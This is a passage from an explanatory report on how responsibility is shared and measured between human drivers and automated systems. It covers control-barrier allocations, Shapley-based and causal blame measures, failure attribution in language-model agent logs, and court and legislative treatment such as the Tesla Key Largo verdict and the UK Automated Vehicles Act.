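Corbin and colleagues tested the auction with four small robots that moved at constant speed and could only steer. Robot 1 met the other three in turn. The researchers programmed the robots to value credit eight times as much after each encounter, so robot 1 won 50, then 71, then 92 per cent of the credit. Its corrective turning totalled 3.4 radians, compared with 5.2 under an ordinary safety filter that minimized the group's correction at each moment. The group's total was about 10.7 radians in both cases, so the auction mainly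 shifted turning from robot 1 to the others. Robot 4, for example, turned 3.5 radians instead of 2.2.

The robots kept a safe distance under both methods. The test covered only one scenario with programmed preferences, so it shows that the auction can shift the burden, but not that people would consider the result fair. If the auction were used on public roads, vehicles whose owners could pay less would do most of the swerving.

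Preference and ability can also conflict. If the motor in the gust example won 90 per cent of the credit, the driver would owe 1.35 but could supply only 0.5. Corbin and colleagues leave guarantees of feasibility within control limits to future work. They also note that robots bid when a conflict begins, before anyone knows how much correction it will require.

### Learning what drivers usually contribute

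Drivers already divide the work of avoiding each other without calculating shares. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, try to infer from recorded traffic how they do it. Their method represents responsibility by weights γ in a joint safety filter, which minimizes

γ₁(u₁ − u₁,desired)² + γ₂(u₂ − u₂,desired)²

A higher weight makes it more costly for that agent to change its plans, so it changes them less and bears less responsibility. In the gust example, if both agents would rather do nothing and the weights are 0.2 for the motor and 0.8 for the driver, the motor supplies 1.2 and the driver 0.3. (The full method adds some smaller terms.)

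Either of two drivers might give way in the same scene, so Remy and colleagues train a neural network to produce a range of likely weights instead of one answer. Because the true weights can't be observed, they judge the network by whether its weights, fed through the filter, reproduce how the cars actually moved.

Remy and colleagues used five minutes of drone recordings from one intersection. Their predicted positions over the next second were wrong by 0.18 to 0.22 metres on average, depending on how they restricted the weights. Assuming that every driver only pursued a desired speed gave an error of 0.41 metres, while a network that predicted movements directly, without weights, gave 0.14. Expressing behaviour as responsibility is therefore somewhat less accurate than predicting it directly, but the result is easier to interpret. In a scene with three cars, the network with weights assigned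 the most responsibility to the cars that had to wait their turn, as the researchers expected.

These weights describe what drivers did, which may differ from what they should have done. The filter penalizes violations of the safety condition but still permits them, so it provides no guarantee. Its best use in an allocation might be to check whether the human's share is realistic. If drivers in similar situations usually contribute about 0.3, a design that needs 0.5 from them is doubtful. The calculation took nearly half a second, which is slow for setting shares while a car is moving.

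### What the guarantees depend on

The soundness proof only adds numbers together, so it is useful only if those numbers are right. Suppose the road is wet and steering has 80 per cent of its modelled effect. A motor that must supply 1.5 and commands 1.5 then delivers only 1.2, while its software records that it has met its share. Designers can allow for this by making the motor command 1.5/0.8, or 1.875. This motor can just reach that level, but then has almost no capacity left to compensate for a driver's lapse.

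Agents must also report their limits honestly. If the motor's supplier reported a limit of 1.2 instead of 2, Sah and Keshavan's program would reduce the motor's share from 1.5 to 1.1 and raise the driver's from 0 to 0.4. Suppliers could therefore avoid work by understating what their components can do. Overstating a limit is more dangerous: if the program used a limit of 2 for the driver, it would assign the driver and the motor 0.75 each, which the driver couldn't supply. Corbin and colleagues' auction rewards honesty about preferences but doesn't verify anyone's limits, and a component's owner may have reasons to withhold its limits.

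Most of these methods also check feasibility only for the present moment. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a wall 24 metres away and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared. If h is the distance to the wall and the designer sets α₁ and α₂ to 1.5, the two-step condition requires braking at only 6 metres per second squared. The car can brake that hard, so the filter detects no problem. But the car needs 25 metres to stop even at full braking, so a collision is already unavoidable. Here h isn't a valid control barrier function for a car with these brakes, because the car can't avoid a collision from some of the states that count as safe. Smaller values of α would have made the car brake earlier. Finding values that work in every state is hard even for one car, and the separate limits of several agents make it harder.

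The assumption that each agent will comply with its share of the requirement suits human drivers least. A robot can receive its share and solve its own optimization problem 50 times a second, but a driver doesn't know the share exists, so the driver's share is in effect a prediction of what the driver will do.

The machine can avoid relying on that prediction by measuring what the driver is doing and supplying the rest:

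u₁ ≥ 1.5 − u₂

This is sound if the measurement is accurate and the motor responds quickly enough, because the two contributions then always add up to at least 1.5. With the original limits it is also feasible whatever the driver does, since the motor can use its full 2.0 to offset the worst case, a pull of 0.5 towards the edge. The system therefore tolerates any lapse by the driver, but it also prevents the driver from leaving the lane on purpose, for example to avoid a crate that the camera has missed.

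Changing the limits doesn't remove this conflict. If the requirement is r, and the motor can supply at most a₁ and the driver at most a₂, then tolerating any action by the driver requires a₁ − a₂ ≥ r. Letting the driver cancel the motor's steering requires a₂ ≥ a₁. These conditions can't both hold when r is positive, so a lane-keeping motor that the driver can always overpower can't fully protect a driver who has slumped against the wheel.

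## Measuring each agent's responsibility after a failure

When a driver and a machine each had a duty to prevent a car crash, the contract blame rule can show that both broke their promises, but not how much each contributed to the crash. Researchers have proposed several numerical measures of each agent's contribution, but these measures give different results even for a very simple crash.

Suppose a car drifts into a ditch while the driver is looking at a phone and the machine has lost track of the lane. Either the driver or the machine could have steered it back alone, so the accident happened only because both failed.

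### Counting what else would have to change

One test of whether an agent caused a crash is whether acting properly would have prevented it. The driver and the machine both caused the crash by this test, but the test fails when more agents contribute to an outcome than were needed. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) gives the example of an election that one candidate wins 11–0. No single vote changed the result, so by this test no voter caused the victory.

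Chockler and Halpern instead count how many other things would have to change before the agent's action made the difference. If the smallest such number is k, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

An action that wasn't a cause has degree 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given voter's switch could change the result, so each vote has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive and has degree 1.

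Nothing else has to change in the ditch crash either, so the driver and the machine both have degree 1. The two degrees add up to 2, so a jury that divides fault in percentages couldn't use them directly.

The degree of responsibility also depends on the causal model, the set of equations that describes how each event depends on others. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If the model includes only who threw, each has degree 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy still has 1/2 but Billy has 0, because his rock never reached it. An investigator can therefore clear an agent by adding one detail to the model. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that also considers what normally happens, since this affects which events people regard as causes.

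Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected before acting. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

If the driver had good reason to believe the machine would hold the lane 99 times in 100, the driver's degree of blame for looking at the phone is 0.01. If the driver should have known that the machine fails 30 per cent of the time in low sun, the degree of blame is 0.3. By this measure, inattention becomes less blameworthy as the machine becomes more reliable. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions leave out an agent's intentions and alternatives, so the definitions don't settle moral responsibility.

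### Shares that add up to one

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among a group, does give each agent a share of the responsibility. To apply it to a crash, we imagine that the agents correct their behaviour one at a time. The agent whose correction first prevents the crash gets all the responsibility for that order, and each agent's share is its average over all possible orders. In the ditch crash, whichever agent goes first prevents it, so the driver and the machine get 1/2 each.

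Now suppose two firms supply the machine and both their parts failed. In one version, each firm supplies a complete lane-keeping system that could have prevented the crash. Any of the three agents could then have prevented it alone, so each gets 1/3 of the responsibility.

In the other version, one firm supplies the camera and the other the motor, so both parts have to work. The driver's correction prevents the crash unless both firms have already corrected their parts. Both firms come before the driver in two of the six possible orders, so the driver's share is 4/6, or 2/3. A firm's correction prevents the crash only if the other firm comes first and it comes second, which happens in one order, so each firm's share is 1/6.

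| Who supplies the machine | Driver's share | Each firm's share | Driver's degree | Each firm's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two firms, either part would have been enough | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Two firms, both parts had to work | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/2 |

The driver did the same thing in all three cases, but the driver's share ranges from 1/3 to 2/3 depending on how the firms divide the machine between them. A carmaker that transferred its camera and motor to separate subsidiaries could reduce their combined share from 1/2 to 1/3 without changing the car.

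The Uber crash in Tempe raises the same problem. Suppose an attentive operator, a better driving system and Volvo's emergency braking would each have been enough to prevent it. Uber wrote the driving system and switched off Volvo's braking. The operator's share is 1/2 if Uber counts as one agent, and 1/3 if the programmers and the people who switched off the braking count as two.

One remedy is to divide responsibility between the driver and the machine first, and then divide the machine's half among the firms. The driver's share is 1/2 in all three cases, and if there are two firms, each gets 1/4. But someone has to decide which agents to group together, and grouping the firms is hard to justify if they have nothing to do with each other.

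Two agents can have the same degree of responsibility even when one mattered more to the failure. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that an agent's degree depends only on the size of the smallest group through which it could have made a difference, not on how many such groups it belongs to. Suppose a car needs working brakes and a command from either the driver or the software to stop. The brakes are dead and neither gives the command. All three have degree 1/2, because each could have made a difference only if one other agent had also changed. The Shapley value gives the brakes 2/3 and the driver and software 1/6 each, because the car cannot stop without working brakes. The paper adds that degrees are meant to be comparable across different models, whereas Shapley shares compare the agents within one model.

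### Recorded crashes

A real crash unfolds over several seconds, in which each agent makes many decisions. In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapt the Shapley value to such a sequence of decisions. For every moment of the recorded crash and every group of agents, they calculate how likely a crash would have been if that group had acted safely at that moment while the other agents acted as they did, and everyone had acted safely from then on. They add up each group's probabilities over time, calculate the agents' Shapley values from the totals, and scale these values into shares of responsibility that add up to 1.

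The method was tested in a driving simulator on three crash scenarios from the US road safety agency. In the first, a car hits a stationary pedestrian while another car drives alongside. The car that hits the pedestrian gets a responsibility share of 1 and the other car gets 0. In the second, a car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle. Either could have avoided the crash by stopping, so each gets 0.5, and a third vehicle nearby gets 0. In the third, a car leaving a petrol station collides with a truck while merging into its lane. The car gets 1 and the truck gets 0 because the truck had no alternative action in the model. If the model had included an option for the truck to brake in time, the two vehicles would have shared the responsibility.

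The equal split in the U-turn crash may surprise anyone who thinks the turning driver should have given way. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out the law and conventional norms. They also haven't extended it to chain collisions.

The assumption that everybody acts safely afterwards means that, when every action has its intended effect, as in the three simulations, only the last moment at which the crash was avoidable counts. Mistakes before that moment and anything that happens after it don't affect the agents' shares of responsibility. If the machine in the ditch example could react faster than the driver, there would be a moment when only the machine could still save the car. The machine would then get all of the responsibility and the driver none, even if the driver had been looking at a phone for ten seconds.

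The calculation took 88 seconds for the crash with three vehicles and 3 seconds or less for those with two, and the time grows exponentially with the number of agents. Niu and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut that first removes any agent that couldn't have reduced the risk by changing only its own actions. This could seriously distort the result when several agents fail together. If the car needed both the camera and the motor to stay out of the ditch, neither firm could have prevented the crash alone. The shortcut would remove both firms and leave the driver with a share of 1 instead of 2/3.

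### The human's unique contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much the human usually influences what a system does, instead of examining one crash. They use entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. For an event with probability p, it is

H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

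An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. The human's responsibility for an outcome Z is the uncertainty that remains once everything the automation measured, inferred and chose is known, divided by the total uncertainty:

responsibility = H(Z, given the automation) / H(Z)

Suppose a machine recommends braking in half of all situations, and the driver makes the final decision. A driver who always follows the recommendation has a responsibility of 0, because the recommendation alone determines what happens, while one who decides independently of it has a responsibility of 1. If the driver follows 90 per cent of the recommendations to brake and 90 per cent of those not to brake, the responsibility is 0.47. At 99 per cent for both, it is 0.08.

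Douer and Meyer applied the model to a theoretical weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not, while a human decides whether to engage them. When the machine was more than twice as good as the human at distinguishing targets from other objects, the human's responsibility fell below 20 per cent. When it was three times as good, the human's responsibility was close to 0. When both were equally good, the human's responsibility was about 40 to 60 per cent if they were accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if they weren't, since an inaccurate machine gives the human little reason to rely on it. The results were the same whether the human had to approve each engagement or could only stop it.

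Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human "in the loop" can be misleading, because people may have little influence even when they have the final word. Their figures for human responsibility assume a rational human who knows exactly how good the machine is, observes different features of the object than the machine does, and agrees with the designers about how bad each mistake is. When the human and the designers instead valued the outcomes very differently, a human working with a machine three times as good as the human had a responsibility of 40 to 50 per cent instead of less than 10, because the machine's recommendations no longer suited the human's aims.

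The measure shows how independent the human's decisions are, but not how good they are. A driver who departs from 10 per cent of recommendations has a responsibility of 0.47 whether the departures correct the machine's mistakes or are random.

In the earlier redundancy calculation, the machine missed 1 hazard in 1,000 and the driver missed 30 per cent of those. The driver's responsibility for whether the car hits a hazard is about 0.22. If the driver were asleep throughout, it would be 0, because the machine alone would determine the outcome. A sleeping driver does have no influence on the outcome, but that does not mean the driver had no duty to stay awake. Douer and Meyer separate this causal measure from role responsibility.

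Douer and Meyer reject Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility as a tool for designing human-machine systems because it concerns one known set of actions, whereas designers need an average over future events. Humans and machines also rarely act as complete substitutes for each other. These are good reasons to use a different measure in design, but someone investigating a single crash needs to know who contributed to it, and an average over thousands of journeys cannot show that.

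### Restricting what others can do

An agent can also contribute to a crash by leaving others with fewer ways to avoid it. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) introduced a measure of this for agents that act at the same time. It compares the number of feasible actions the affected agent has with the number it would have had if the other agent had behaved as expected:

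(feasible actions if the other behaves as expected − actual feasible actions) / feasible actions if the other behaves as expected

If a pedestrian has 10 safe moves when an approaching car stops and 4 when it drives on, and people expect it to stop, driving on gives the car a responsibility score of (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. If the car has a green light and people expect it to continue, driving on gives it a score of 0. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends the measure from movement on a grid to continuous movement.

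If several agents block the same moves, the measure has the same problem as the simple test in the 11–0 election. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, describe a robot crossing a group of pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If only the robot or only the first pedestrian had stayed still, the other would still have blocked those moves, so each scores 0. George and colleagues therefore also score groups. If both had stayed still, the second pedestrian would have had two more moves, so the robot and the first pedestrian are responsible as a group.

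They then rank the agents in tiers. The first tier contains the agents that restrict the affected agent on their own and the smallest groups that do so jointly. Each later tier contains agents that make a difference only in combination with agents in earlier tiers. In one example, the individual scores identify only one agent that restricts another, while the group scores identify six, in three tiers. Tiers are less precise than Shapley shares, but they show whether an agent acted alone or with others.

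In the ditch crash, the machine was expected to steer the car back. If it had, the driver could safely have done nothing or steered back too. Because it didn't, the driver's only safe option was to steer back. The machine's failure removed half the driver's safe options, so it scores 0.5. The driver scores 0.5 by the same reasoning. These scores match the Shapley shares only by coincidence. If the model distinguished nine ways of failing to steer back instead of one, the driver would have 10 safe options with a working machine and 1 without, and the machine would score 0.9.

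This measure works better for cases where the motor overpowers the driver. If the motor's pull leaves the driver no way to stay in lane, the score is 1, which supports the driver's excuse that they had no alternative.

### Properties that cannot hold together

The disagreements between measures might suggest that researchers simply haven't found the right one yet. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that some desirable properties are incompatible. They consider agents that work together and score less than they could have. Four of the properties they define are:

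- Efficiency: the blame adds up to exactly the score the agents lost.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally to the loss get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent that doesn't contribute to the loss, alone or in any group, gets no blame.
- Performance monotonicity: if an agent switches to a course of action that does at least as well, given what the others do, its blame doesn't rise.

No method can have all four properties, as a small example proves. A crate lies in the road, and only the left side is clear. If the driver and the machine both steer left, the car gets past and scores 10. Otherwise, it stops safely and scores 4.

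Suppose the driver steers left and the machine steers right. The car scores 4, so the loss is 6. The driver has already done everything needed, so by invariance the driver gets no blame, and by efficiency the machine gets all 6. Now suppose the driver brakes instead, while the machine still steers right. The car still scores 4, but both would have to change to reach 10, so by symmetry and efficiency they get 3 each. The driver's blame has risen from 0 to 3 although the score stayed the same, which violates performance monotonicity.

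In this example, it seems reasonable to give up performance monotonicity, because the driver has stopped doing part of the job. But suppose braking early stops the car more gently and raises the score to 5. A driver who knows that the machine will steer right should then brake. Under the Shapley value, braking increases the driver's blame from 0.5 to 2.5. Penalties based on these shares would discourage drivers from responding well to a machine's mistake.

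Triantafyllou and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation of shared control, in which two agents direct the same moving object and one can override the other. Under the Shapley value, the agent that could override didn't get its lowest blame when it acted on a correct model of its partner.

Other methods fail in different ways. Under marginal contribution, each agent's blame is the improvement it could have made alone. The Banzhaf index averages an agent's contribution over all the groups the others could form, instead of over orders. Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose their own method, average participation. For each possible group, it divides the loss the group could have avoided equally among the members that matter, then averages over all groups.

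The comparison of the methods used a four-agent task in which every agent failed. The table gives the total blame, calculated from the formulas, as a multiple of the loss.

| Agents needed to prevent the loss | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

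Marginal contribution has performance monotonicity, but with four agents it assigns blame for four times the loss if any one of them could have prevented it, and no blame if two or more had to cooperate to prevent it. Average participation never assigns more blame in total than the loss, and it satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but it leaves 93 per cent of the loss unassigned if all four agents had to cooperate. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose. Shares of compensation need to add up to the whole, which favours the Shapley value. Performance monotonicity may matter more for penalties meant to improve behaviour.

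### Finding the culprit in logs

Nobody can observe each agent's true share of responsibility for a crash, so researchers can't easily check whether an attribution is right. They can run a more limited test on teams of language-model agents, which are programs that use language models to work on a task together. These agents take turns, and a log records each step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 184 failures by 127 such teams, which had been trying to answer difficult questions with tools such as web browsers. Three experts decided which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step it made the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction, with the later steps adjusted accordingly, would have turned the failure into a success.

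Under this rule, if the machine lost track of the lane a second before the driver looked at the phone, the machine alone would be responsible for the ditch crash. Niu and colleagues' method would not count that first second, because the driver could still have saved the car. The experts' answers are therefore correct only under the rule they used. The experts also found the rule hard to apply. They spent 84 hours in total and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their answers before discussing them.

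Zhang and colleagues then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to find the responsible agent and step. It identified the agent in 53.5 per cent of cases when it read the whole log at once, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. Its best result for the exact step was 14.2 per cent, when it read the log one step at a time, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

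The methods did better when their results were combined across failures. For one hand-built team, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. Engineers may therefore be able to use automated attribution to find a system's weakest component, even when the attribution is too unreliable to assign blame for a single failure.

Later results are better but still far from reliable. *DeFA* (2026) reports that the step-by-step method identified the right agent in 41 to 47 per cent of the same 184 failures and the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent, and came within three steps of the error in about 60 per cent. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results differently, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it tested was markedly worse at finding the step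 than the agent. Part of the reason is that one agent may take many steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

A newer collection, Who&When Pro, relies less on experts' judgement. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. They know which agent and step caused each of the resulting 12,326 failures. The inserted errors can leave clues, so *BLADE* (2026) removes information that would reveal their location before testing its methods. *DeFA* notes that some of these failures have more than one acceptable answer.

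Runs with one inserted error are also easier to judge than the ditch crash, in which two agents failed independently. Good results on these runs would show that a method can find a single cause, but not that it can divide responsibility among several.

### Models, standards and records

Each measure requires different information about a failure.

| Measure | Causal model | Standard of correct behaviour | Record |
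|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | How each event depends on the others | An alternative action for each agent | What each agent did |
| Shapley value for recorded crashes | The probability of a crash after every combination of actions | The actions that minimize that probability | Every agent's position and actions over time |
| ResQu | How information passes between human and machine | None | Many similar decisions by a system whose behaviour is stable |
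| Reduction of feasible actions | Which moves remain possible after every combination of actions | The move people expect from each agent | Every agent's position and action |

The duties that designers allocated before the crash can serve as the standard for judging responsibility, but only if the agents could carry them out. In the fog example, the allocation became sound only if whoever braked started within 0.5 seconds. The driver counts as a cause of the crash only if the model assumes the driver could have braked that quickly, which a person can't do. Investigators should therefore check what each agent was able to do before calculating shares of responsibility. Otherwise, the calculation will give the driver a precise share for failing to do something impossible.

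Logs of shared control are usually less complete than logs of language-model agents, since they may not record what the driver was trying to do. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that when logs are incomplete, no agent should get more blame than it would if everything were known. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

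To avoid overstating an agent's blame when the record is incomplete, an investigator can calculate that agent's blame under every version of events that fits the record and use the lowest figure. Suppose that keeping a car in its lane in a gust takes torque from both the driver and the steering motor. The motor's log shows that it failed, but the sensor that measures the driver's torque was broken, so nobody knows whether the driver applied enough. If the driver did, the motor's Shapley share of the blame is 1 and the driver's is 0. If the driver failed too, each has a share of 1/2. The lowest figures are 1/2 for the motor and 0 for the driver, so half of the responsibility is assigned to neither.

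In simulations, treating estimates of the agents' behaviour as fact typically gave some agents too much blame. The cautious approach avoided this but assigned less blame in total as the uncertainty grew. If investigators adopted it, companies could reduce their expected blame by keeping poorer logs, unless someone penalized them for the missing records.

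## How courts, laws and the public divide responsibility

Jurors have to divide responsibility for a crash even though researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash and the driver 67 per cent. According to The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*, this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

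### The Key Largo crash

Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, after dark. He dropped his phone and reached down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked beside the road. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

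McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla (2025) argues in its post-trial motion that he alone caused the crash, because no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. McGee admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. But he also testified, according to the blog Cases of Note (2025), that he had expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake or overlooked something.

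The victims' lawyers alleged three design defects: Autopilot worked on a road it wasn't designed for, it checked for hands on the wheel instead of eyes on the road, and the automatic emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's lane. The first two complaints are about whether McGee was likely to do his share of the driving, and the third is about what the car should have done when he didn't. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the verdict suggests the jury agreed with the complaints about roads and attention.

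Tesla objects that the victims' experts never identified a 2019 car with all of these features, but General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that watched the driver's face with a camera and worked only on mapped motorways, which weakens the objection. Tesla's argument about causation is better. Even if the car had refused to engage Autopilot on that road, McGee might still have looked for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. The case against Tesla therefore depends on whether he would have behaved differently without Autopilot or with closer monitoring, and his testimony about relying on Autopilot is some evidence that he would have.

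### From 33 per cent to $243 million

The jury valued the victims' losses separately from each side's share of the fault. The law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) gives the full amounts as $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Each side's share of these losses is the full amount multiplied by its percentage of the fault.

| Compensation (millions of dollars) | Benavides's family | Angulo | Total |
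|---|---|---|---|
| Full amount | 59.0 | 70.0 | 129.0 |
| Tesla's 33 per cent | 19.5 | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| McGee's 67 per cent | 39.5 | 46.9 | 86.4 |

McGee had already settled with the victims, and Tesla doesn't have to make up any difference between his settlement and his 67 per cent.

The jury didn't have to explain its percentages, which don't match the measures described earlier. For example, if the driver and the car could each have prevented the crash alone, the Shapley value would give each half the responsibility. Jurors also consider how badly each party behaved, which the Shapley value ignores.

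The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the total to about $243 million. Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only if there is clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. Tesla's 33 per cent share of responsibility doesn't directly reduce the punitive damages, but it could still affect them. Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, which would be about $128 million. A cap of three times the full compensation would be $387 million and wouldn't reduce the award.

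Although the jury put most of the fault on McGee, Tesla therefore owes nearly twice the full value of the victims' losses.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

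In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Angulo and Benavides's estate replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when Curley reported that Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict (2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

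The two sides also disagree about how the verdict will affect safety. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that companies will stop adding safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out others. It warns that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane might also brake when nothing is there and be hit from behind. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, as Curley reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

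Both groups have an interest in the outcome. The Chamber's example is reasonable but concerns only one of the three alleged defects. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads wouldn't make a car brake unnecessarily.

### Crashes that no jury divided

In 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The jury in McGee's case found Tesla partly responsible even though McGee had also overridden the cruise control with the accelerator. The NTSB's finding establishes who commanded the acceleration, but not whether a better design would have checked the command, and the NTSB doesn't decide liability.

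Another case would have tested more clearly what happens when a driver and a machine both miss a hazard, but Tesla settled it before trial. In 2023, a Model S on Autopilot struck a fire truck that was blocking a California motorway with its lights flashing. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*, Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes, and the data reportedly showed that he had generally kept contact with the wheel. The judge allowed the family's misrepresentation claims to proceed and called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". The settlement came less than two months before the trial was due to start on 26 October 2026, and its terms are secret.

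Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* cites a report that Tesla settled at least four other Autopilot cases between the verdict and February 2026. In the Key Largo case, it had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla had also won an earlier Autopilot trial. Because the parties choose which cases to settle, those that reach a jury aren't a representative sample. One jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault in a case with an unusually careless driver, so lawyers can't treat that figure as a carmaker's usual share.

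### Comparative fault

Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility in percentages. In Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own percentage of the compensation, so if one can't pay, the victim bears the loss. Since 2023, the state has generally barred people more than half at fault for their own injuries from recovering anything. If McGee had been injured in a crash under the new rule and a jury had again found him 67 per cent at fault, he would get nothing from Tesla.

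Comparative fault gives both drivers and manufacturers a reason to be careful, but each pays for only part of the harm. Suppose a camera that monitors the driver's eyes would prevent one crash like this, with losses of $129 million, for every million cars sold. The camera would then prevent an average of $129 of harm per car. A manufacturer that pays 33 per cent of the losses would save only about $43 per car, so it would lose money by installing a $100 camera.

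The real incentive to install the camera may be stronger, because punitive damages add to the cost of leaving it out. Installing it might also persuade juries that the design isn't defective, which would protect the manufacturer from liability for crashes the camera fails to prevent.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility according to who is driving. The government can authorise a car as self-driving if the car can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. Instead, a company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the car's driving. The person remains responsible for other things, such as insuring the car.

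If the car needs the person to take over, it must issue a "transition demand", and the immunity ends if the person doesn't respond within a set period. The Act requires that period to be long enough for someone to prepare and take control. The car must also deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. These requirements give the driver a task they can feasibly do and allow for a lapse during the handover, which just naming someone responsible would not do.

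Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Victims therefore don't have to prove what went wrong in the software.

The rule gives the company that controls the driving a strong reason to make it safe. But it also gives manufacturers a reason to hand control back early, or to sell a system as driver assistance so that the driver remains responsible throughout. The immunity wouldn't have covered McGee, because Autopilot requires supervision, and it wouldn't cover a driver who shares the steering wheel with a lane-keeping motor. The Act deals with traded control and leaves shared control to the ordinary law of driving and product liability.

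The Act restricts marketing that could mislead drivers into thinking an unauthorised car can drive itself. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable British drivers don't have the immunity yet.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they weren't negligent. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law, while earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. The revised directive explicitly covers software, and a manufacturer can be liable for defects introduced by its own updates.

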